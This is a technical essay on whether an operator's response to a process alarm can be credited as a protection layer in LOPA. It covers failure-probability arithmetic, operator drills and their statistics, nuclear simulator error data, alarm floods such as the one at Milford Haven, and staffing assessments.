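Anderson's second principle implies that some credit is possible, so his position is less absolute than that of the 10% who give none. A company can test whether its safety depends on an alarm by setting the alarm's PFD to 1 and recalculating. The polymerisation reactor, which has a limit of 10⁻⁷ fires a year, depends on the operator until the team adds the automatic trip. With the trip and no credit for the alarm, the frequency is 10⁻⁸ a year, so the design meets the limit and the operator's response adds further margin.

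Bridges and colleagues reply to the sceptics that instrumented systems fail as well. They also argue that a person, unlike a simple trip, can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. A trip at an oil refinery costs over a million dollars an hour in lost production, according to exida. The Energy Institute says that in some processes an automatic response may also create a greater safety risk than the one it removes.

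The first reply is true but resolves little. A company can test a trip on a schedule and estimate its failure rate from many identical units, whereas two operators on different shifts may differ widely, and the same operator may differ from one night to the next. Supporters of the second reply tend to leave out that an operator who is free to dismiss a false alarm is also free to dismiss a true one, and that operators who see many false alarms learn to expect the next one to be false too. Human judgement is most valuable where an unnecessary shutdown is itself dangerous and the operator can check the alarm against an independent reading.

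Giving no credit is a sound rule for the worst accidents, where a tenfold error in the worksheet could lead to many deaths. It is probably too strict as a rule for every scenario, because it would assign the same value to a well-rehearsed response with 40 minutes to spare as to a response that nobody has trained for.

### Claims of 0.01

exida allows a PFD of 0.01 for a drilled response, but only for a small fraction of a plant's alarms, and it notes that most process plants rarely achieve the condition. A site that claims it has also gone beyond a factor of 10 and must build the whole function to IEC 61511.

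Equipment failures alone rule out most such claims. In the invented loop, even if the operator failed only once in a hundred demands, the function would still have a PFD of 0.068, a risk reduction factor of about 15. To reach a PFD of 0.01 with the allowance split equally, the operator and the equipment could each fail on only about 0.5% of demands.

The methods for estimating human error give little support for a failure probability of 0.01. SPAR-H starts at 0.011 under nominal conditions, already above the target for the entire function. In the adapted method, an operator under high stress would have to practise the response about 37 times a year, or once every ten days, to reach 0.5%. The summary of the nuclear handbook gives a 1% chance of misdiagnosis with 40 minutes available, which would leave no allowance for errors in carrying out the response. Bridges and colleagues do report error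 rates of about one in a hundred, but for individual steps in procedures such as starting up a process unit, where the operator already knows what to do.

Directly proving a failure probability below 0.01 would also take a long time. To be 95% confident of it, a site would need about 300 responses in a row without a failure, compared with about 30 for 0.1. An alarm that sounds once a year would take about 300 years to produce that many responses. Drills could produce them sooner, but only if the site accepts results from many operators and similar alarms as evidence about one operator's response to one alarm.

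### Treating 0.1 as a ceiling

Bridges and colleagues use 0.1 as the lowest failure probability a response can have in LOPA, however favourable the calculation. This is the most defensible of the three positions, because the whole-chain arithmetic shows that good equipment and a practised operator can achieve 0.1, and the available estimates do not support a much lower value. Stauffer, Sands and Strobhar (2017), in *Plug the Holes in the Swiss Cheese Model*, use 0.1 as the highest failure probability a protection layer can have and still count as an IPL. They write that a poor layer fails more than 10% of the time, easily approaching 50%.

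The ceiling does not settle how to credit a function that falls slightly short, such as the one with a PFD of 0.142 in the table above. Under the rule that Bridges and colleagues apply to the human part, a result above 0.1 gets no credit. A third of the survey's respondents would apparently enter a risk reduction factor of about 7 instead. A sharp cut-off discards some real protection and tempts a team to adjust a multiplier until the result is 0.099. Entering 0.142 avoids both problems but implies more precision than any method of human reliability analysis has. For the polymerisation reactor, using 0.142 instead of 0.1 would raise the first result from 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ fires a year. A team with a limit of 10⁻⁷ would then need to improve the procedure, the practice or the equipment, or add the trip, because it could not round the result down to meet the limit.

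## Procedures, training and proof that operators respond

The estimated probability that an operator will fail to respond is valid only if the operator knows the response and has practised it. A company therefore needs a written procedure, training and drills before it claims the credit, and must maintain them for as long as the credit stays in the worksheet.

Bridges and colleagues print part of a hazard study that follows this order. A plant draws liquid from a group of storage spheres, and when one runs low, operators have more than 60 minutes after the alarm to switch to another. The study team still called the response only a possible IPL. It recommended a written guide and one practice a year for every operator in the unit, after which the response would count. The example has a flaw, though, because the listed cause, a failure to switch spheres in time, looks like an operator's error.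 Under the paper's own rule on independence, the operator who missed the switch gets no credit for responding to the alarm, however good the guide is.

### The written response

Bridges and colleagues call the written instructions for responding to an alarm a troubleshooting guide because their writers can rarely predict the state of the process when the alarm sounds. A good guide has four headings. The entries below are invented examples for the storage tank that overflows 24 minutes after its alarm.

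| Heading | Possible entry for the tank |
|---|---|
| Immediate action | Close the inlet valve from the control room |
| Decide if the alarm is real | Compare the level with a second gauge |
| Find and fix the cause | Check the planned volume and the tank that the line feeds |
| Fix or bypass the problem | Send the rest of the delivery to another tank |

The order of the first two headings affects the outcome. Closing the valve first loses a few minutes of delivery if the alarm is false, while checking first uses up part of the 24 minutes if it is real. If an unnecessary shutdown is dangerous enough to justify checking first, the guide should set a time limit for the check and name the independent reading to use. At Buncefield the gauge was stuck, so checking it again would only have confirmed the wrong level.

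Much of the guide's content can come from the hazard study. If the study lists an open bypass valve as a cause, the guide includes a step for the operator to make sure the bypass is tightly closed. If the study lists a relief valve as a safeguard, the guide includes a step to check that the path to the valve is open. Process experts then complete the draft.

The guide can leave the diagnosis flexible, but it should state exactly which reading requires action and which action prevents the accident. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, want procedures to be at least 95% accurate. They assume an operator is certain to skip or make a mistake on any step the procedure leaves out.

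Many companies now put the guide in the control system, where the operator can open it with one click. But Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, points out that the operator often has no time to consult it, so operators have to practice the response until it is second nature.

### Training, tests and audits

Every operator who might be on duty when the alarm sounds needs to be trained. Bridges and colleagues include operators on all shifts and the stand-ins who cover illness, holidays and training days. An untrained stand-in can raise the average failure probability substantially even by working only a few shifts. For example, if regular operators fail on 5% of demands and a stand-in who works one shift in ten fails on all of them, the average failure probability is 0.145, which is above the 0.1 claimed for the response.

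Bridges recommends that operators first read the guide and then practise the response in a classroom or on a simulator. They discuss why the action matters and which judgements the guide leaves to them, and learn which tools they need. After an optional written exam, they do hands-on practice in the control room or the unit. Some problems, such as a locked valve or a missing wrench, will show up only during practice in the unit. Bridges and Clark mention manual valves that take several operators more than an hour to close, even with a wrench.

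The equipment needs its own tests, because an operator can pass every drill even if the sensor has failed. *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, a conference abstract by Logerot, an Emerson specialist, lists a working instrument and an alarm that nobody has disabled, shelved or suppressed among its conditions. Logerot also wants operators to know that they are part of the safety system. Some responses need two people to act correctly. If each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the other, both succeed only about 90% of the time, which leaves no allowance for equipment failures.

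The site keeps a record of each drill, filed under both the response and the worker. Auditors then check that the procedures, training and results justify the claimed PFD. Bridges and colleagues say the first audit typically comes after one year and later ones every five years. Five years is long for a barrier that depends on people, because a site that stopped its drills just after an audit could keep the credit for most of that time, even as new operators joined without ever practising the response. A yearly check that the drills have taken place would remove much of this risk with little effort.

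### Four ways to validate a claim

Validation means checking that the PFD in the worksheet is right for the site. Bridges and colleagues rank four methods from weakest to strongest:

- Expert judgement: experienced people review the response and the value claimed for it.
- Generic data: the site compares the value with published figures from similar settings and watches for updates.
- Prediction: an analyst calculates the value from conditions such as stress, practice and the quality of the procedure.
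- Site data: the site counts successes and failures in drills or in responses to real alarms.

Bridges and colleagues argue that a procedure and a training programme are not enough to justify a PFD of 0.1, but they accept 0.1 on expert judgement if a response passes their screening for time, instructions, a single responder and feedback. A response can pass even if nobody at the site has ever seen an operator carry it out, so the screening is better suited to deciding which alarms need testing first.

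Prediction has a different weakness, which an example from Bridges and Clark illustrates. The temperature rises in a tank of monomer, the raw material for a polymer, and a runaway reaction may burst the tank. A control-room operator sees the alarm and contacts a colleague in the field, who directs a water cannon at the tank. The calculation starts from an error probability of 0.01 and multiplies it by factors for the number of steps, practice, stress, communication and feedback:

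0.01 × 1 × 1.57 × 6 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.047

If the control-room operator can start the cannon directly and watch it on video, the communication factor falls from 5 to 1 and the feedback factor from 0.1 to 0.05. The result is 0.005, and Bridges and Clark would accept a PFD of 0.01, subject to an adjustment for site-wide conditions such as fatigue. The new arrangement is surely better, but the tenfold improvement comes entirely from two factors that an analyst picked from a scale, and the calculation leaves out failures of the sensor and the cannon. The 2026 paper caps the credit at a PFD of 0.1, which is safer.

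Site data are the strongest evidence because they come from the people who will have to respond. Responses to real alarms are especially useful because the operator has to notice the alarm and feels the pressure of a live event. Most credited alarms rarely sound, so a site usually needs drills to get enough data.

### Drills at three companies

Bridges and Clark describe drills at a small batch plant in Texas, a specialty chemicals plant in Alberta and an ammonia and urea plant in Malaysia. A supervisor or engineer chose an operator at random, usually with little warning, and gave them a card that named an alarm and the maximum allowable response time. The operator decided what to do and went out to the equipment to do it, while the supervisor timed the response. Operators passed if they completed the required action within the time on the card.

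The table gives all 12 published responses. The last column is calculated here from the number of tests.

| Country and alarm | Tests | Average time (min) | Limit (min) | 95% upper bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA: high temperature in generator | 6 | 2.3 | 10 | 0.39 |
| USA: loss of acid flow to generator | 12 | 2.2 | 10 | 0.22 |
| Canada: low seal gas pressure at bearings | 5 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.45 |
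| Canada: high lubricating oil temperature | 5 | 6.3 | 30 | 0.45 |
| Canada: low level in steam drum | 5 | 4.9 | 15 | 0.45 |
| Canada: very high lubricating oil temperature | 5 | 6.1 | 30 | 0.45 |
| Malaysia: high level in ammonia absorber | 10 | 5.1 | 15 | 0.26 |
| Malaysia: low temperature at ammonia compressor | 10 | 4.9 | 15 | 0.26 |
| Malaysia: low level in carbon dioxide compressor drum | 10 | 7.0 | 15 | 0.26 |
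| Malaysia: high level in carbamate condenser | 10 | 6.1 | 15 | 0.26 |
| Malaysia: high pressure in carbamate condenser | 10 | 5.0 | 15 | 0.26 |
| Malaysia: high pressure at steam controller | 10 | 5.4 | 15 | 0.26 |

Operators passed all 98 tests. Even the slowest average response time, 7.0 minutes, was less than half the time allowed. Each test took about 15 minutes to run. Staff who had resisted the first tests came to support them, partly because people who watched a test also learned the response.

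The drills therefore show that these companies had set achievable tasks and that their operators knew them. Other plants could also afford to run such drills. Judging how far the drills support a PFD of 0.1 requires statistical analysis.

### The strength of a clean record

If an operator fails with probability p and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

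p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the failure probability were above the bound, a record with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. For five tests the bound is 0.45, so each of the four Canadian results, taken alone, is consistent with an operator who fails on two demands in five. A site needs 29 tests with no failures, or 46 with one failure, to bring the bound down to 0.1, but no response in the table was tested more than 12 times.

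Bridges and colleagues list a measured PFD of 0 for each response and a value of 0.1 for LOPA. The 0.1 is much more cautious, but it is a rule of the method and does not follow from five or ten tests.

Stress makes the target harder to reach. The paper allows for stress by doubling the observed error rate, but this has no effect when no errors were observed. Doubling the upper bound on the error rate is a more sensible check.

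| Tests counted together | Number | Upper bound | Doubled for stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response with 5 tests | 5 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| One response with 10 tests | 10 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Both responses in the USA | 18 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| All four in Canada | 20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| All six in Malaysia | 60 | 0.049 | 0.097 |
| All three companies | 98 | 0.030 | 0.060 |

Only Malaysia has enough tests of its own to stay below 0.1 after the doubling, and only if its six responses count as one. The bound also does not cover the equipment. In the hypothetical alarm loop used earlier, the human error probability could be no more than 0.044, and even the figure for all 98 tests exceeds that when doubled.

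The drills also did not test whether an operator would notice the alarm, because the card announced it. The operators probably only acted out the final step, since performing it could upset a running plant. Staff at the sites suggested adding surprise and disorientation under controlled conditions, and using simulators to include detection and diagnosis. Another option is to inject a test signal at the sensor without telling the control room, on equipment where this is safe. The drill would then test the sensor and the display as well as the operator.

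### Pooling people and tasks

The case for pooling test results starts with the time testing takes. Bridges and Clark imagine a unit with 20 operators and 130 credited responses. Testing every operator on every response once a year takes 2,600 tests. At 10 minutes each, that is about 430 hours, or 22 hours per operator, roughly 1% of the working year. Even then, each response gets only 20 tests a year. Supporting a failure probability of 0.1 for each response separately would take two years without a failed test, or three with the allowance for stress.

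They propose testing a random sample instead. If all the operators and responses form one group, 131 tests a year are enough, at about an hour per operator. The whole group fails validation if 8 or more tests fail, or 4 or more with the allowance for stress. The first limit is sound, because a group with a true failure probability of 0.1 would pass only about 4% of the time. The second is slightly too lenient, because halving the permitted number of failures does not preserve the confidence level. A group with a true failure probability of 0.05 would pass about 10% of the time.

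If the responses are less alike, the site can split them into 10 groups of 13 and run 91 tests in each group. The figure of 91 includes a correction for the limited number of operator and alarm pairs. Without the correction, it would be 138. The correction comes from the inspection of goods, where an inspected part stays good or bad. But an operator who responds correctly in March may still fail in June, so one test does not establish how an operator will respond to the same alarm later. With 91 tests and 5 permitted failures, a group with a failure probability of exactly 0.1 would pass about 10% of the time.

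Bridges defends treating operators alike because every site eventually judges each of them competent to work unsupervised, and he expects such operators to be within 90% of one another's skill at troubleshooting. But permission to work alone sets a minimum standard for the whole job, and operators who meet it may still differ in how they respond to an alarm they have never heard. The three companies also reported that responses did not vary with the operator or alarm tested. Since nobody failed, however, the drills could not show whether some operators were more likely to fail than others.

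Pooling results across operators is nevertheless reasonable for estimating the average PFD used in LOPA, because whoever is on shift must respond to a real alarm. The tests must include night shifts and stand-in operators in proportion to their share of duty time. Repeated tests of the same people provide weaker evidence than the same number of tests on different people. If ten people had each taken all six Malaysian drills, and the correlation between one person's results were 0.5, the 60 tests would carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. The upper bound would then rise from 0.049 to about 0.16. The papers do not give the number of people tested.

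Pooling across alarms is harder to justify because each row of the worksheet covers the credit for one particular alarm. A response that fails on 30% of demands would pass five tests out of five about 17% of the time, and clean results on easier alarms could then hide the weakness. A group should therefore contain only responses with similar diagnosis, equipment, walking distance and time pressure, and each response should have at least a few tests of its own. Pooling across companies is the hardest to justify. A plant in Texas can't demonstrate its operators' performance with drills in Malaysia, although drills at both sites are useful generic evidence that well-prepared operators can respond.

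Bridges suggests that after a year or two of drills a site might validate the response by another method, such as expert judgement. Stopping the drills, however, could remove the practice that produced the good results. A site can reasonably measure less once it has enough data, but it should keep practising.

### Error rates in nuclear simulators

Nuclear control-room simulators provide much larger samples, and their tests include whether crews notice that something is wrong. The NRC sponsored a database called SACADA, in which a plant's own trainers rate how crews perform specific tasks during simulator sessions. *Example Use of the SACADA Data to Inform HRA* (Chang, Franklin and Criscione, 2016) analysed 7,042 ratings collected up to April 2015 from training at a nuclear station and from simulator experiments.

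| Type of task | Ratings | Unsatisfactory | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting or monitoring | 1,367 | 10 | 0.73% |
| Understanding or diagnosing | 1,001 | 16 | 1.6% |
| Deciding | 1,990 | 17 | 0.86% |
| Acting | 1,838 | 33 | 1.8% |
| Communicating outside the control room | 846 | 13 | 1.5% |

The detection row includes monitoring of other indications, so 0.73% is not an error rate for alarms alone. If a response consists of one task from each of the first four rows, and the tasks fail independently, the chance of at least one unsatisfactory rating is 4.9%, close to the 0.05 that Bridges and Clark expect for an alarm response under the best conditions. This result gives some support to a failure probability of 0.1 for a whole alarm function with good equipment, but it does not support 0.01.

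The comparison is rough, and Chang and colleagues present their figures only as an illustration because they had not validated the data. Trainers also apply stricter criteria than a risk analyst would. One crew was rated unsatisfactory because it was slow to switch to the procedure for an overheating reactor core, although the supervisor caught the delay and the crew kept control of the plant. In another case, an operator assumed that the level in a water tank would stop falling and so did not stop all the pumps drawing from it, and nobody corrected the mistake. Each case counts as one unsatisfactory rating, although only the second resembles a failed protection layer.

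Chang and Franklin (2018), in *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates*, list stress, crew composition and success criteria among the differences that analysts must allow for when they apply simulator data to real events. By then the SACADA database had grown to about 25,000 ratings. The NRC has since released part of it, with data up to March 2019 and a separate file on detecting alarms.

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute built a second database, HuREX, from specialists' reviews of videos and logs of simulator sessions. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes about 45,000 data points from a reactor type with a fully digital control room. The probability of an error in gathering a piece of information was 0.00043. It rose to 0.0019, about 4.5 times as high, when the crew had urgent additional tasks. These rates are far below SACADA's, partly because one HuREX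 data point may be the reading of a single indicator, whereas a SACADA task can cover several steps of a procedure. An alarm response contains many such readings and actions, so 0.00043 is not an estimate of the probability that the response fails.

Kim and colleagues also compare three analyses of the same emergency action, in which the crew cools a reactor that has lost its normal water supply by pumping in water and releasing it through relief valves. All three used SACADA, a database of about 18,000 ratings, but they differed in how the action was divided into tasks and which records were considered comparable. Their estimates were 0.019, 0.039 and 0.061, so the largest was more than three times the smallest. More data reduce the statistical uncertainty, but an analyst still has to decide which records resemble the response being assessed.

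According to Chang and Franklin, the NRC and other organisations ran the International Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Empirical Study and a companion American study between 2007 and 2011. Several operating crews handled simulated events, while separate teams of analysts used various methods to predict the crews' performance. This design tests the prediction methods more directly than it measures how often an operator misses an alarm.

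Like process operators, nuclear crews watch displays, recognise a fault, choose a response and carry it out, but they work in much more favourable conditions. A nuclear control room always has several operators who could respond, as Bridges and Clark note, while many chemical plants have fewer. In the HuREX data, reviews by the person who erred or by a colleague caught between 10% and 50% of errors, depending on the task, but a lone operator would have no colleague to review their work.

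The amount of training differs too. One American nuclear plant gives each operator about 200 hours of refresher training a year, including 60 spent demonstrating responses to critical alarms. The sampling plan for the imagined chemical unit allows about one hour. A process plant should therefore treat the simulator rates as what a well-trained crew can achieve, and use its own drills to find out how close its operators come.

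## Alarm floods and operators with several tasks at once

Each row of a LOPA worksheet covers one accident sequence, and the operator's PFD of 0.1 in that row assumes that the operator is free to deal with it. Each drill at the three companies also involved only one card, one alarm and one response. A real upset can set off dozens of alarms, and the operator may have to respond to several of them within minutes.

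An alarm function needs more than its own sensor and valve to be independent of the initiating event. For example, a power dip that stops a cooling pump also stops other machines, and each of them sets off alarms. These make the operator less likely to respond successfully to the pump failure, an effect that an ordinary probability of failure on demand (PFD) does not include.

### Alarm rates and their targets

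Sites measure the load by the alarm rate, the number of alarms per operator in a given period. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which lasts until the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A nuisance alarm is one that the operator can do nothing useful about, often because its limit is too close to normal operation or an instrument is faulty. One example is a chattering alarm, which repeatedly switches on and off.

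A standing alarm stays on as long as its condition persists, and is called stale after about 24 hours. If a tank's high-level alarm has been on for a week because staff are keeping the tank unusually full, a further rise in level will not sound it again, so the alarm function's PFD is 1 for that week and it earns no credit.

The Safety Centre gives these targets for large process plants with a central control room:

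| Measure | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, per operator console | About 1 | About 2 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | Up to 20 | More than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Below 1% | Up to 2.5% | Above 2.5% |
| Stale alarms | Fewer than 5 (IEC and ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | Up to 20 | More than 20 |

It took them from the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, which it treats together with IEC 62682, and the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191. The IEC standard and the EEMUA guide both have newer editions, so a site setting targets now should check the figures in those.

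The target of one alarm in ten minutes comes from the time a response takes. The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes to assess the situation, act and see the process recover before taking on another alarm. Ten alarms in ten minutes would then create 100 minutes of work. An operator may be able to read alarms at that rate but cannot respond fully to each one. Chemical Engineering's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* says operators can keep up with ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple, such as a stopped pump that needs restarting. They may manage only a few an hour if the alarms take some diagnosis, such as a high tank level.

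In *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate considers one alarm every two minutes in steady operation likely to be too demanding. During a major upset, it considers two to ten alarms a minute hard to cope with, and above ten a minute it expects operators to stop using the alarm system. Even below one a minute, operators may struggle if several alarms need complex responses.

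The target for time in flood can also give false comfort. One per cent of a year is 88 hours, which would hardly matter if demands on a credited alarm came at random. Suppose an operator misses one alarm in ten in calm conditions and every alarm in a flood. With random demands the average PFD is 0.109. If three demands in ten come during a flood, it is

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37

and the risk reduction factor falls to 2.7. The analyst therefore needs to know what share of the demands on the alarm come during floods, which the site's overall flood percentage does not reveal.

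### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, lightning upset the process at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, jointly owned by Texaco and Gulf. Operators faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before an explosion, according to HSE. Human Factors 101 puts the rate at more than one every two or three seconds. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had 275 alarms to recognise, acknowledge and act on. If they shared the alarms equally, each had about 125 in ten minutes, more than twelve times the threshold for a flood.

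During the upset, several operators failed to identify that liquid was building up in a knock-out vessel, which separates liquid from gas on its way to the flare. The vessel overfilled, and the explosion that followed caused damage that cost about £48 million to repair. Most of the refinery's 2,040 alarms appeared as high priority, although many only gave information, and nothing distinguished the safety-critical ones. HSE recommended making the safety-critical alarms distinguishable and limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor.

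However, fewer alarms might not have prevented the accident. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists other failings, including a control valve that was shut when the control system indicated it was open. The screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. An operator with only a few alarms would still have seen the valve shown as open, but would have had more time to notice that other readings contradicted this.

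HSE also paid for a survey of alarm systems in the chemical and power industries. Bransby and Jenkinson (1997), in *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries*, described the project while it was under way. Their final report, which HSE published in 1998, drew on visits to 15 plants and a survey of 96 control room operators. They concluded that the problems at Milford Haven were widespread in industry and preventable.

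The conference paper *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) cites an average of about 5 alarms per ten minutes from an HSE survey, probably the same one. That is five times the target and matches the rate that the Norwegian regulator considered likely to be over-demanding. At that rate, an operator could be overloaded even during normal operation, although the figure is more than twenty years old and may no longer be typical.

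### Experiments with different alarm rates

The Center for Operator Performance, an American consortium of operating companies and automation vendors, commissioned experiments at Louisiana State University to find out whether the accepted alarm rates were correct. The experiments used a simulated liquid pipeline. In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, Uhack (2010) tested 39 volunteers in ten scenarios each. The volunteers were engineering and construction management students, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* Half of the scenarios listed alarms in time order and used colours to show priority, and the other half grouped them by priority.

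Buddaraju then tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in repeated one-hour sessions at higher alarm rates (*Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, 2011).

| Experiment | Participants | Alarms in ten minutes | Main drop in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uhack | 39 students | 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 | Between 10 and 20 |
| Buddaraju | 25 working operators | 15, 20, 25 and 30 | Response time differed between 25 and 30 |

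The students responded to and acknowledged alarms significantly faster with the grouped display. A companion article by Uhack and Craig Harvey, also titled *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, reports a significant difference between the displays at 20 alarms in ten minutes. The working operators also responded faster on average with the grouped display, but the difference was not statistically significant.

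Experience may explain why the operators' performance dropped at a higher alarm rate than the students' did. But the lowest rate Buddaraju tested was 15, already a flood, so the experiment could not show whether working operators slow down between 10 and 15. He tested the rate of 30 only with the grouped display. Together the two experiments suggest that the threshold of ten is reasonable and perhaps slightly cautious for practised operators with simple tasks, but not that an operator can carry out ten complex responses in ten minutes.

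Nor do the experiments supply a PFD, because a slower response leads to a failure only if it uses up the time available.

Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, separated the effect of alarm rate from that of irrelevant alarms. Alarms arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and participants watched for targets that made up 2%, 6% or 10% of them. Detection depended on the interval but not on the percentage of targets. At Milford Haven an alarm sounded about every 2.4 seconds in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, which is within the range tested. The result suggests that removing irrelevant alarms helps mainly by reducing the alarm rate. But a laboratory session is too short to show how years of false alarms affect an operator's trust.

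### Nuisance alarms and trust

Suppose a level alarm sounds falsely once a month and gives one true warning a year. Only one alarm in 13 is then true. An operator who assumes that each alarm is false will usually be right and save work, but may cause an accident by ignoring the true one.

Operators who distrust an alarm probably respond more slowly before they stop responding at all. At first they look for another reading to confirm the alarm, or wait to see whether it clears. Later they may acknowledge it without looking. exida notes that incidents involving human error often include a failure to respond to an alarm, with nuisance alarms as a frequent direct or indirect cause. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that when an alarm system is poor in normal conditions, operators stop believing the alarms and get into the habit of ignoring them. During an upset they may stop using the alarms and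 look for the cause some other way.

A modest loss of trust is enough to spoil a credit. In the invented alarm loop used earlier, the equipment works on 94.1% of demands and the operator responds correctly to 95% of alarms. If the operator also dismisses one alarm in ten as false, the PFD becomes

1 − 0.941 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.195

and the risk reduction factor falls from 9.4 to 5.1. Announced drills will not reveal this loss, because operators know they are supposed to treat the alarm as real.

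The gas plant at Longford, Australia, where explosions killed two people in September 1998, had 300 to 400 alarms a day. Operators routinely ignored them, according to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, an industry briefing. The daily figure averages two to three alarms every ten minutes, about half the average cited from the HSE survey. Operators may therefore stop trusting alarms at rates well below those that would overload them. In one incident, investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute.

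### Justifying every alarm

The usual remedy is alarm rationalisation. A team that includes operators and specialists asks what each alarm warns of, what the operator should do, how much time there is and what happens if nobody acts. If an alarm requires no action, the team removes it or turns it into a status message. Otherwise, the team sets the alarm's limit and priority and records the reasons. With three priority levels, the IChemE Safety Centre's target is about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high. Under that target, roughly 100 of Milford Haven's 2,040 alarms would have been high priority.

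A full review takes a lot of work, so engineers at existing plants often start with "bad actors", the few alarms that most often sound unnecessarily. They can stop an alarm from chattering by adding a delay or a deadband, a margin that the reading has to cross before the alarm resets. A delay leaves the operator less time to act, so the analyst has to include it in the response time for a credited alarm. The Safety Centre suggests checking proposed changes against alarm records from the past month or year. That period has to include a serious upset, or the check will cover only normal operation.

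Rationalisation does less to prevent floods, because a flood can consist entirely of justified alarms. After an emergency shutdown, the operator should expect low flow and low pressure, although the same readings would have been serious before it. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate wants the system to suppress such expected alarms and display those that still matter, such as a valve that has failed to close. It also wants a separate display of key alarms, including every important safety-related one, that operators can still use during an overload.

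Stanton et al. doubt that alarm reduction has worked as well as its supporters expected, and suggest that it deprives operators of information. The Norwegian principles partly address this concern by distinguishing suppression, which removes an alarm from the main displays but keeps it available in more detailed ones, from filtering, which makes it unavailable everywhere. The directorate does not recommend filtering. Suppression is also risky, because its logic may identify the plant's state incorrectly and hide an alarm that the operator needs. A credited alarm should stay visible in any state where its accident can still happen.

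None of this work provides a number for the worksheet. ISA-18.2 requires sites to rationalise alarms but, as exida points out, does not specifically address claiming the operator's response as a protection layer. The Norwegian principles come closer, because they call for designers to demonstrate, for all credible accident scenarios, that the number and rate of safety-related alarms do not overload the operator. A company could make this a condition for credit and keep the alarm's 0.1 only for causes that pass the test.

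### Enough people at the worst moment

Alarm rates measure only part of an operator's work. HSE had seen chemical sites reduce their operating teams and was concerned about how the remaining staff would handle emergencies, so it commissioned a method for checking staffing. The consultancy Entec published the method in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (HSE contract research report CRR348/2001). Brabazon and Conlin (2001) designed it to flag when a site has too few people, without calculating an ideal number.

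The team first chooses scenarios, including the worst cases for consequences and for workload. For each scenario, it records who controls the process, who can help, where these people are at the start and how quickly the danger develops. If staffing differs at night or at weekends, the team may need to repeat the assessment for those times.

It then works through eight trees of mostly yes-or-no questions, three on detecting the problem and five on diagnosis and recovery. The trees cover absences from the control room, telephone calls, paperwork, nuisance alarms and the reliability of radios. The arrangement fails if an operator could miss the first warning and nothing further would prompt a response, but it can pass at that point if the process trips to a safe state by itself.

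A second part rates training, fatigue, teamwork and other matters on "ladders" that run from poor to best practice. A plant can claim a rung only if it has fully met every rung below. Brabazon and Conlin left out a total score because good results on one ladder could hide poor results on another.

In an invented example, one operator covers two heated units from a control room, with one colleague in the field. Each unit has the same timing as the heated vessel used earlier, with 22 minutes from the alarm to the point of no return and 30 minutes from the alarm to the accident. For one unit, the operator needs 1 minute to detect the alarm, 10 to decide and 2 to shut off the heat. The total of 13 minutes is less than half of the 30, so each unit's alarm looks acceptable in its own worksheet row.

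In the demanding scenario, a power dip stops the cooling on unit A and the stirrer on unit B. The symptoms differ, so the operator has to diagnose each unit separately.

| Question | One unit upset | Both units upset |
|---|---|---|
| Can the operator recover in time? | Yes, in 13 of 22 minutes | No, the second unit takes until minute 25 |
| If the operator misses the first alarm and a second sounds 5 minutes later? | Yes, in 13 of the remaining 17 minutes | No |
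| Could the field operator be detained elsewhere? | Possibly | Yes, at the other unit |

The combined arrangement fails, and the order in which the operator works determines which unit loses its protection. If the procedure puts unit A first, unit A's alarm can keep its credit for the power dip, but unit B's gets none. If the operator is equally likely to start with either unit, the response to each alarm is too late half the time and has a PFD of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, the same as for two highly dependent responses.

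Suppose unit B's own faults and the power dip each occur 0.1 times a year. The worksheet, with a PFD of 0.1 for both causes, has 0.02 demands a year passing the alarm layer. If unit A always comes first, the true figure for unit B is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.11

a year, or five and a half times as many. (How often unrelated alarms overlap by chance is a separate question, which needs a queue calculation.)

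In the first tree, the team compares the operator's longest absence with the shortest time in which the scenario becomes unrecoverable. A ten-minute absence easily passes this test, since that time is 22 minutes. But if the operator learns of the alarm only on returning, the 13-minute response ends at minute 23, one minute too late even for a single unit. The team should therefore include the absence when it uses a later tree to judge whether recovery in time is feasible.

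Normal operation also becomes busier. If two units each meet the target of one alarm in ten minutes, an operator who covers both receives two, which is already sub-optimal. If both units peak at ten alarms during the same upset, the operator receives 20.

Brabazon and Conlin see extra staff as one of several remedies. The site could install an automatic trip on one unit, give the two units separate power supplies or arrange for a second trained person to reach the control room within a few minutes. A single button that safely shuts down both units would also help if the operator could press it before finishing either diagnosis. Better screens are a less certain substitute for people. In nuclear simulator experiments that the report reviews, an extra crew member helped little when the crew had an advanced interface, but computerised interfaces increased workload, especially in smaller crews.

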